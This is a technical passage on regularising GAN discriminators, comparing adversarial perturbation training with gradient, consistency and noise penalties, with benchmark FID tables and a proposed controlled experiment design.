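$$-\eta\,J J^\top\,\nabla_{G(z)} V$$

where $V$ is the GAN objective and $J$ contains the derivatives of the image with respect to the generator's weights. The generator thus moves its images in a direction derived from the discriminator's gradient, much as an attack would. This only approximates an attack, because the next minibatch uses new noise. It should also work less well with five discriminator updates per generator update, as in the DAT experiments, than with two, as in AS-GAN. That would make explicit attacks on generated images more useful for DAT.

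If DAT perturbs only real images, the discriminator could also learn to treat the perturbation as a sign that an image is real, because every real image in training has one and no generated image does. Perturbing both kinds of image makes this harder. AS-GAN reduces the problem by also training on clean real images. Nobody has tested this explanation, and FastGAN also trains mostly on perturbed real images, although its perturbations are partly left over from other minibatches.

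The baselines also differ. SN-GAN already limits the discriminator's gradient, but the DCGAN that Liu and colleagues tested did not, so attacking only real images had more room to improve it. Li and colleagues also took each run's best FID and used $\epsilon=1$ throughout, although they found that about 0.6 worked best when perturbing both real and generated images.

FastGAN's stated objective also includes perturbations of generated images, but Zhong and colleagues don't compare that version with the one they used, so FastGAN's design doesn't settle the question.

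Perturbing only real images is the faster starting point. On CIFAR-100, perturbing generated images as well improved AS-GAN's FID only from 26.54 to 26.24 and made each epoch 16% longer. It makes sense to test both versions on a GAN that updates the discriminator several times per generator update.

The generator's update should never include the attack. When Li and colleagues perturbed generated images during that update, SN-GAN's FID rose from 19.75 to 309. They conclude that the perturbation spoils the gradient the generator learns from.

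### How many attack steps to take

More steps bring little benefit. Liu and colleagues compared FGSM with PGD on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255.

| Attack | FID | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.05 | 19.8 |
| FGSM | 25.50 | 26.4 |
| PGD-2 | 25.31 | 34.1 |
| PGD-4 | 24.99 | 42.1 |
| PGD-12 | 25.12 | 80.4 |

Four attack steps improved the FID by half a point over FGSM but took 59% longer, and twelve steps were no better than four. FGSM made each epoch 33% longer than the baseline. The paper's overhead figure of about 25% is the attack's share of AS-GAN's total time.

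One step is a reasonable default, but the best number of steps also depends on their size. With $\epsilon=0.6$, DAT gave its best results with two steps, but with $\epsilon=1$ the FID got worse as the number of steps increased. If the code doesn't clip the total perturbation, extra steps make it larger, so $\epsilon$ needs retuning when the number of steps changes.

### Signs that training is failing

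If the attack is too strong, the discriminator may stop distinguishing real images from generated ones. Its loss then settles near $\ln 2\approx0.69$ per image, which is the loss when it gives each image a one-half probability of being real. If the code adds the losses for real and generated images, the total is about 1.39. With the hinge loss, the corresponding values are 1 and 2.

An ideal GAN also ends with a loss near $\ln 2$, but its images are good. If the images are still poor, the discriminator has failed, and its accuracy on clean images will confirm this. In a successful AS-GAN run, the discriminator classified 99% of real images correctly without an attack and 93% under FGSM at 1/255. Without adversarial training, the figures were 98% and 50%.

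This failure can be severe. Detectors of AI-generated images failed to converge under standard adversarial training, although their task is often easy without an attack. In *GenSyn10* (2026), all 17 classifiers told real CIFAR-10 images from synthetic ones with over 97% accuracy when the training and test images came from the same generators. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* used a dataset of 360,000 real and 360,000 generated images. After PGD training at a radius of 8/255, one detector's accuracy on clean images was 50.6%, and with a radius of 1/255 it was still only 50.8%. The same type of network learned to tell dogs from cats under adversarial training.

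This failure doesn't always occur. A detector built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, kept 98.3% clean accuracy on the same dataset with one variant of adversarial training. But it didn't become robust either, classifying only 0.2% of images correctly under PGD.

The paper attributes the collapse to a drop in mutual information between the network's features and the labels. However, it estimates mutual information by subtracting the loss from the entropy of the labels, which is $\ln 2$ for two equally common classes. A loss of $\ln 2 $ therefore automatically gives an estimate of zero, so the measurement describes the collapse but doesn't explain it.

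GANs can avoid this collapse, as AS-GAN shows. Its discriminator has crude early fakes to reject, and it probably also helps that AS-GAN trains on clean images and uses a weak attack. Another precaution is to introduce adversarial images only once the network can do the task. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) did this by fine-tuning trained detectors on data that included 6,000 adversarial images. The equivalent in a GAN is to raise the perturbation radius gradually from zero.

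Falling diversity is harder to see in the loss. A practical check is to fix 100 noise vectors, generate images from them at regular intervals, and see whether the images become more alike. In a conditional GAN, each class should have its own check. Li and colleagues ran a simpler test on points from nine clusters of unequal size. An ordinary GAN missed some of the small clusters, and DAT recovered them much better.

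The FID may also improve for a while and then get worse. Reporting only the best checkpoint hides this, so it helps to report the average FID over the last 20 epochs as well, as Liu and colleagues do. If the gap between the two scores widens only when the attack is on, the radius is probably too large. The learning rate or the GAN itself is the more likely cause if the gap also widens without the attack.

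### What can distort the FID

The FID depends on how many images go into it, because it compares estimated means and covariances. Even if the real and generated images had exactly the same mean features, the estimated means would differ by chance. With $n_r$ real and $n_g$ generated images, the first term of the FID would on average be

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_r-\hat\mu_g\|^2=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)}{n_r}+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)}{n_g}$$

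instead of zero. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 generated images cuts the last part by a factor of ten. The error also grows with $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)$, which measures how much the generated images vary, so this term puts a more diverse GAN at a disadvantage when samples are small. Using the same number of images for two models therefore doesn't entirely remove the bias.

This may largely explain why Zhong and colleagues' real CIFAR-10 images scored 5.30 with 5,000 samples in the generated set, while their real ImageNet-143 images scored 0.48 or less with 50,000. The datasets differ, so sample size may not account for the whole gap, but an error of several points is larger than the one-point effect of FastGAN's attack on CIFAR-10.

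Tiny changes to the images can also change the FID greatly. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) used 100 PGD steps to push the Inception features of real images as far as possible from their original values. They then compared the perturbed images with the originals.

| Images | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet, FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 |
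| Perturbed by up to 0.005 | 142.45 | 3,013.33 |
| Perturbed by up to 0.01 | 473.19 | 7,929.01 |
| Optimised noise | 9.94 | 1.05 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these perturbations are at most 1.3 and 2.6 levels, about as small as those used in GAN training. For the last row, Alfarra and colleagues adjusted random noise until its features matched those of real photographs. The result still looked like noise, but its FID on ImageNet was far better than FastGAN's 19.41.

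GAN training doesn't attack Inception, so errors this large are unlikely in practice. But adversarial training changes the faint patterns that a generator produces, and Inception may respond to them in ways that people wouldn't. Alfarra and colleagues suggest replacing Inception with an adversarially trained version of it. The resulting score, R-FID, was much harder to manipulate. Reporting it next to the FID, together with a random sample of images, would show whether an improvement depends on the choice of network.

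### A controlled test

A fair test has to separate the effect of the attack from that of the extra discriminator updates that come with it. FastGAN's ablation switched off adversarial training but didn't include other uses of the same passes. The following five versions would cover the main alternatives for a method with two replays.

| Version | Second discriminator update | Discriminator passes per generator update |
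|---|---|---|
| Attack | Same real images, adversarial perturbation | 5 |
| Zero perturbation | Same real images, unchanged | 5 |
| Random signs | Same real images, each pixel moved up or down by $\epsilon$ at random | 5 |
| New images | A different minibatch of real images, unchanged | 5 |
| Single update | None | 3 |

The single-update version is important because replaying unchanged images didn't help in AS-GAN's test. If that holds more generally, skipping replays could free enough time for up to two thirds more generator updates.

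The test should run as follows:

1. Keep the networks, loss, batch size, cropping and learning-rate schedule the same in every version. The number of discriminator updates must also match, except in the single-update version.
2. Tune the learning rate for each version with the same number of trials, and tune the radius for the attack and random-sign versions. Use separate random seeds for tuning and for the final runs.
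3. Train each version with at least five seeds, and report every run, including collapsed ones.
4. Generate 50,000 images per evaluation and compare them with the same set of real images each time.
5. Give every version the same clock time on the same GPU, excluding evaluation, and adapt the learning-rate schedule to that time. Record the FID at fixed intervals.
6. Choose a target FID before the final runs, and report how long each version takes to reach it as well as its best and final scores.

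Five seeds may not be enough. If the FID has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs and each version is run $n$ times, the difference between the two versions' average FIDs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With five runs and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.32, so a one-point gain would be fairly clear. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.63, and a one-point gain could easily be chance.

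If the attack beats zero perturbation but not new images, it only compensates for the harm of repeating images, and loading another minibatch is simpler. If random signs do equally well, the attack's direction doesn't matter and noise is enough. If the single-update version reaches the target FID first, the replays don't save time, even if the attack gives a better FID for the same number of generator updates.

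## Choosing between adversarial training and other discriminator regularisers

FastGAN, AS-GAN and DAT use attacks to stop a discriminator from reacting sharply to tiny changes in an image. Most other GANs instead limit the discriminator's weights or add a penalty to its loss for the same purpose. These alternatives differ in where they constrain the discriminator and how much they slow each update.

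### What each method computes

Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, which is the most the layer can stretch any input. In a plain network whose activation functions don't stretch their inputs, this limits the Lipschitz constant to about 1 everywhere. The estimate needs only a few matrix-vector products per layer, regardless of minibatch size.

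The other methods act at particular images. WGAN-GP adds a gradient penalty to the Wasserstein loss. *CANMentor* (2026), an intrusion-detection system for vehicle networks, still trains a generator this way, with the discriminator loss

$$\mathbb{E}[D(\tilde x)]-\mathbb{E}[D(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)\|_2-1)^2\big]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $\tilde x$ a generated one, and $\hat x$ a random point on the straight line between them. The penalty pulls the length of the discriminator's gradient towards 1. This is a problem at the end of training, because a non-zero gradient keeps pushing the generator away from perfect images even after it has learned to produce them.

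Zero-centred penalties pull the gradient towards zero instead:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\|\nabla_xD(x)\|_2^2 \qquad\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\|\nabla_xD(x)\|_2^2$$

*Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, lists these penalties and added noise as two ways to make GAN training converge near the solution.

Consistency regularisation penalises changes in the discriminator's output when the image changes in a way that shouldn't matter. *Consistency Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adds $\lambda\,(D(x)-D(T(x)))^2$ to the discriminator's loss, where $T$ shifts the image by a few pixels and flips it at random.

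| Method | What it limits | Where | Extra work per discriminator update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | How far each layer can stretch its input | Everywhere | A few matrix-vector products per layer |
| WGAN-GP | How far the gradient's length is from 1 | Between real and generated images | A gradient of a gradient |
| $R_1$ and $R_2$ | The squared length of the gradient | Real images ($R_1$), generated images ($R_2$) | A gradient of a gradient for each |
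| Consistency | The change in output under shifts and flips | Usually real images | One pass on the altered images |
| Free adversarial training, $m=2$ | The loss under a harmful small perturbation | Real images, in FastGAN | A second pass on the real and the generated images |

### Why a gradient penalty needs second derivatives

Write $g=\nabla_xD_\theta(x)$ for the discriminator's gradient with respect to the image. To train with $R_1$, the optimiser needs to know how the length of $g$ changes with the weights:

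$$\nabla_\theta\|g\|_2^2=2\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}g$$

The matrix $\partial g/\partial\theta$ contains second derivatives, taken once with respect to the image and once with respect to the weights. Software can compute the product without building the matrix, but it has to backpropagate once to find $g$ and then again through that calculation, which is called a double backward pass.

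Adversarial training uses $g$ only to choose the perturbation, which it then treats as a constant. The weight update is an ordinary gradient at $x+\delta$. It still contains second-derivative information, because for a small $\delta=\epsilon g/\|g\|_2$,

$$\nabla_\theta D(x+\delta)-\nabla_\theta D(x)\approx\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\delta=\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta\|g\|_2$$

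The difference between two ordinary weight gradients therefore approximates the gradient of a penalty on $\|g\|_2$. The approximation gets worse as the radius grows, but it needs no special software.

### Time and image quality in small GANs

Zhang and colleagues timed discriminator updates in a small convolutional GAN on CIFAR-10. The GPU made 66.3 updates per second without a penalty, 51.7 with consistency regularisation and 29.7 with the WGAN-GP penalty. Consistency regularisation made each update take 28% longer, while the gradient penalty more than doubled the time. AS-GAN's one-step attack made a whole epoch take 33% longer, but that figure includes the generator's updates.

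A gradient penalty can slow training much less if it isn't applied at every update. Some GANs apply it once every 16 updates and multiply it by 16 to compensate. At the speeds above, that would lower the average overhead from 123% to about 8%, which is less than the overhead of consistency regularisation.

Zhang and colleagues also compared image quality, with spectral normalisation in every discriminator. The table gives the best FID over several optimiser settings.

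| Dataset and network | No penalty | WGAN-GP penalty | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 24.73 | 25.83 | 18.72 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 19.00 | 19.74 | 14.56 |
| CelebA, small convolutional network | 25.95 | 22.57 | 16.97 |

The gradient penalty made the CIFAR-10 images slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it adds little because spectral normalisation already controls the Lipschitz constant. Consistency regularisation helped in every case. It also improved the FID of BigGAN, a larger conditional GAN, from 20.42 to 11.48 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.75 to 6.66 on ImageNet. Training on shifted and flipped images without the consistency penalty left the FID almost unchanged, so the gain came from that penalty.

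DAT, which uses an attack, lowered SN-GAN's FID on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 points. Consistency regularisation lowered the ResNet's FID by 4.4 points from a similar baseline and needed less extra computation. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different evaluation images and tuning. It doesn't prove that consistency regularisation is better, but it is a good reason to try it first.

Penalising generated images as well lowered the small network's FID from 20.21 to 15.51, but raised the ResNet's from 14.93 to 15.07 and BigGAN's from 11.48 to 12.51.

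### R3GAN: a relativistic loss with two penalties

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built a simple modern GAN, R3GAN, around $R_1$ and $R_2$. Its discriminator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{D(G(z))-D(x)}\big)\big]+R_1+R_2$$

and its generator tries to raise $D(G(z))-D(x)$. The loss is relativistic, an idea from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), because it depends only on how a generated image scores relative to a real one. With an ordinary loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake, which encourages mode collapse. Comparing each fake with a real image keeps a boundary near every real image.

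The relativistic loss doesn't always converge by itself. Huang and colleagues proved that adding either $R_1$ or $R_2$ makes it converge if training starts close enough to the solution. In practice, training starts far from the solution, and they needed both. They tested this on StackedMNIST, which combines handwritten digits into 1,000 equally common kinds of image. The last column measures how unevenly the generator covers those kinds.

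| Loss | Kinds of image generated | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |
| Ordinary, $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |

With $R_1$ alone, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded, and no penalty weight between 0.1 and 100 prevented it. Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, so a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator near generated ones. FastGAN could have the same weakness because it attacks only real images. However, StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, trains well on faces with $R_1$ alone.

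Huang and colleagues then stripped StyleGAN2 of its special features and rebuilt it in stages. They trained each version on the same number of 256-pixel face photographs from the FFHQ dataset.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Stripped StyleGAN2, with $R_1$ | 12.46 |
| + relativistic loss and $R_2$ | 11.65 |
| + modern residual network | 9.95 |
| + wider grouped convolutions (R3GAN) | 7.05 |

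The new loss accounts for only 0.8 of the 5.4 points gained after stripping, and the new networks account for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the better networks possible, but no run in the sequence tests this by combining the final network with the old loss.

Trained to convergence, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on FFHQ, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It reached 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet at 64 pixels. FastGAN's FID on CIFAR-10 was 11 points higher than R3GAN's, and its smaller sample of images is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Since the networks, losses and training lengths also differ, the gap is weak evidence of whether $R_1$ and $R_2$ are better than an attack.

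### Random noise instead of a gradient penalty

Double backward passes become impractical in very large networks. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) turned a diffusion model into a generator that needs one step instead of 25. Their method, APT, continues training the model as a GAN on real images and videos. The generator and discriminator each have about 8 billion parameters. Training at that size relies on software that splits a model across GPUs, saves memory and speeds up attention layers, and this software did not support double backward passes.

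Lin and colleagues therefore replaced $R_1$ with

$$\lambda\,\big(D(x)-D(x+\xi)\big)^2$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise. This is consistency regularisation with noise as the alteration. Without it, the discriminator's loss fell quickly to zero and the generator produced plates of colour. With it, training remained stable long enough to be useful, and Lin and colleagues stopped image training after 350 generator updates, before quality began to fall. Image training used 128 to 256 H100 GPUs and video training used 1,024.

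People compared APT's one-step images with images the original model made in 25 steps. For visual fidelity, the share preferring APT's images was 37.2 percentage points higher than the share preferring the original's. The original model led by 13.1 points on correct structure and 8.1 on matching the prompt. For video, APT led by 10.4 points on fidelity but trailed by 38.5 on structure.

Anyone copying the penalty should check whether the code treats $\sigma$ as the variance or the standard deviation of the noise. Lin and colleagues describe it as the variance and use $\lambda=100$, with $\sigma=0.01$ for images and $\sigma=0.1$ for videos. The effective weight on the squared gradient is then $\lambda\sigma$, or 1 for images and 10 for videos. If the code treats $\sigma$ as a standard deviation, the weight is $\lambda\sigma^2$, or 0.01 and 1. *VDOT++* (2026), a few-step video generator, divides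 the penalty by $\sigma^2$, so its weight of 30 applies directly to the squared gradient.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

For small noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $s$ in each entry, $D(x+\xi)-D(x)\approx g\cdot\xi$, and the square of this change averages $s^2\|g\|_2^2$. The random penalty is therefore proportional to $R_1$ on average. A penalty on the squared change under the worst-case perturbation is also proportional to $\|g\|_2^2$, so the two methods penalise the same quantity when perturbations are small.

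Random noise and worst-case perturbations differ in how precisely they measure the discriminator's sensitivity to its input. Noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ dimensions has a length of about $s\sqrt d$, but most of it points in directions that barely affect the output. A worst-case perturbation of the same length changes the output by $s\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. This is $\sqrt d$ times the typical effect of noise, or about 55 times for a 32×32 colour image.

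A larger weight can compensate for a random perturbation's smaller average effect, but not for its randomness. The squared change for one image has a standard deviation $\sqrt2$ times its mean. If all $N$ images in a minibatch have gradients of the same length, the relative error of the averaged penalty is $\sqrt{2/N}$. This is about 1.5% for APT's image minibatches of 9,062 and about 71% for *VDOT++*, which trained on four GPUs with one sample on each. A worst-case perturbation should therefore be most useful with small minibatches.

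Adversarial training need not take much longer than adding random noise to the images. The discriminator's ordinary pass on real images can also supply the input gradient, as in free adversarial training, so both methods need one extra pass on perturbed images. However, with random noise the discriminator can process clean and perturbed images together, while adversarial training has to finish the first pass before starting the second. Random noise also avoids the risk that the discriminator learns to exploit a predictable attack, as classifiers do in catastrophic overfitting.

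### Successors in 2025 and 2026

APT's noise penalty spread quickly to other one-step generators. *SeedVR2* (2025) builds on APT to restore damaged video. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined the noise versions of $R_1$ and $R_2$ with a relativistic loss. It applied the penalties to only a quarter of each minibatch, with no observed loss of quality. Its one-step generators reached an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet at 256 pixels, and 1.94 with a 112-layer network. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (May 2026) reported 1.29 on the same task with a different approach.

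The best evidence on how well the noise penalty works comes from *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026), which compares it with three alternatives. The experiments turn SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator. The discriminator passes each image through a frozen image encoder, and small trainable networks called heads then score many positions in the image.

| Penalty | What it measures | FID |
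|---|---|---|
| Jacobian $R_1$ | Squared gradient of every score, averaged | 11.03 |
| Pooled $R_1$ | Squared gradient of the average score | 12.08 |
| Feature $R_1$ | Gradient with respect to the encoder's features | 13.65 |
| Noise penalty from APT | Change in output under random noise | 14.49 |

The noise penalty did worst, 2.4 points behind pooled $R_1$. Its randomness may not be the reason, because Jacobian $R_1$, which did best, is also random. It multiplies each score by a random sign and takes the gradient of the sum. This takes no longer than pooled $R_1$ but can also penalise gradients that cancel out when the scores are averaged. For example, if two scores have gradients $g$ and $-g$, the pooled penalty is zero however large $g$ is.

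Li, You and Huang searched over weights for their own penalty, and every weight they tried beat pooled $R_1$. They don't describe a similar search for the noise penalty, so less tuning may explain some of its deficit. They also needed limits on the heads, including spectral normalisation. Without those limits, training collapsed even with pooled $R_1$.

A frozen encoder also makes it possible to compute exact penalties without a double backward pass. *AgentGarten* (2026), which turns the output of game engines into realistic video, does so in three steps:

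1. Backpropagate through the head and the encoder to get $g$.
2. Calculate how the encoder's features change when the input moves along $g$.
3. Calculate how the head's output changes when the features move in that direction, and backpropagate through the head alone.

This gives the exact gradient of $R_1$ or $R_2$ for the head's weights, but only because the encoder's weights don't change. *OSOR* (2026), a method for removing objects from images, instead applies $R_1$ to the encoder's features, a simpler version that came third in ROAD's comparison.

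### One-stage training

Another way to speed up GAN training is to stop calculating the same gradient twice. Ordinarily, generated images pass through the discriminator once to update the discriminator and again to update the generator. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks in One Stage* uses a single pass for both.

With the original GAN loss, the generator's gradient at a generated image is the discriminator's gradient multiplied by $-1$. With the loss that researchers normally use, the ratio depends on the image's raw score $s$:

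$$\frac{\partial L_G/\partial s}{\partial L_D/\partial s}=\frac{-\sigma(-s)}{\sigma(s)}=-e^{-s}$$

For an image that scores $-2$, the ratio is $-7.4$. The ratio is the same in every layer, so the method can calculate it at the output and rescale the gradient when it reaches the image. Batch normalisation breaks this relation because it mixes information between images, so the discriminator uses group normalisation instead.

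Based on the number of operations, training should be at least a third faster. On three datasets of 64-pixel images, three types of GAN reached their best quality 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as with ordinary training. Across ten types of GAN, the average FID over five runs improved in 23 of 28 comparisons. FID worsened most for a Wasserstein GAN on faces, rising from 35.66 to 39.77.

One-stage training saves time but doesn't make the discriminator smoother, so it could be combined with a regulariser. FastGAN in its current form is poorly suited to one-stage training because its discriminator also predicts classes. The generator and discriminator have different class losses, so no single ratio converts one gradient into the other.

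### Which method suits which budget

The evidence for each method comes from models of very different sizes.

| Method | Largest or main test | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Free adversarial training (FastGAN) | ImageNet, 128 pixels | 1–4 GTX 1080 Ti GPUs |
| One-stage training | 64-pixel images, small convolutional GANs | One Quadro P5000 |
| Consistency regularisation | BigGAN on ImageNet, 128 pixels | One V100 for the speed test |
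| Exact $R_1$ and $R_2$ (R3GAN) | ImageNet at 64 pixels, faces at 256 | Not compared here |
| Exact $R_1$ with a frozen encoder (ROAD) | Generator with about 2 billion parameters | Not compared here |
| Noise penalty (APT) | Two networks with 8 billion parameters each | 128–1,024 H100s |

For a GAN trained from scratch on small images, R3GAN's loss is a strong starting point because it comes with a complete, tested network. For an existing GAN with spectral normalisation, consistency regularisation is easier to add than a WGAN-GP penalty and has better evidence to support it. If the discriminator has a frozen encoder, exact $R_1$ is practical even with a large generator. The noise penalty is most suitable when the whole discriminator is trainable and too large for double backward passes.

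Free adversarial training is harder to rank against other regularisers because the main comparisons leave it out. Neither R3GAN's ablation nor ROAD's test of four penalties includes a worst-case perturbation, and Zhang and colleagues compared consistency regularisation only with gradient penalties. The closest evidence is older and uses other attacks. In the DAT experiments on CIFAR-10 with the original GAN loss, a gradient penalty did slightly worse than DAT but better than Zhou and Krähenbühl's adversarial regularisation.

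ROAD's setup would suit a direct test of whether using the attack's direction justifies the time spent computing an extra gradient. The test would replace the random noise in APT's penalty with one step along the input gradient, then tune the weight and radius of both versions equally. A second comparison with exact $R_1$, applied every 16 updates and given the same training time, would show whether avoiding second derivatives helps at that size.
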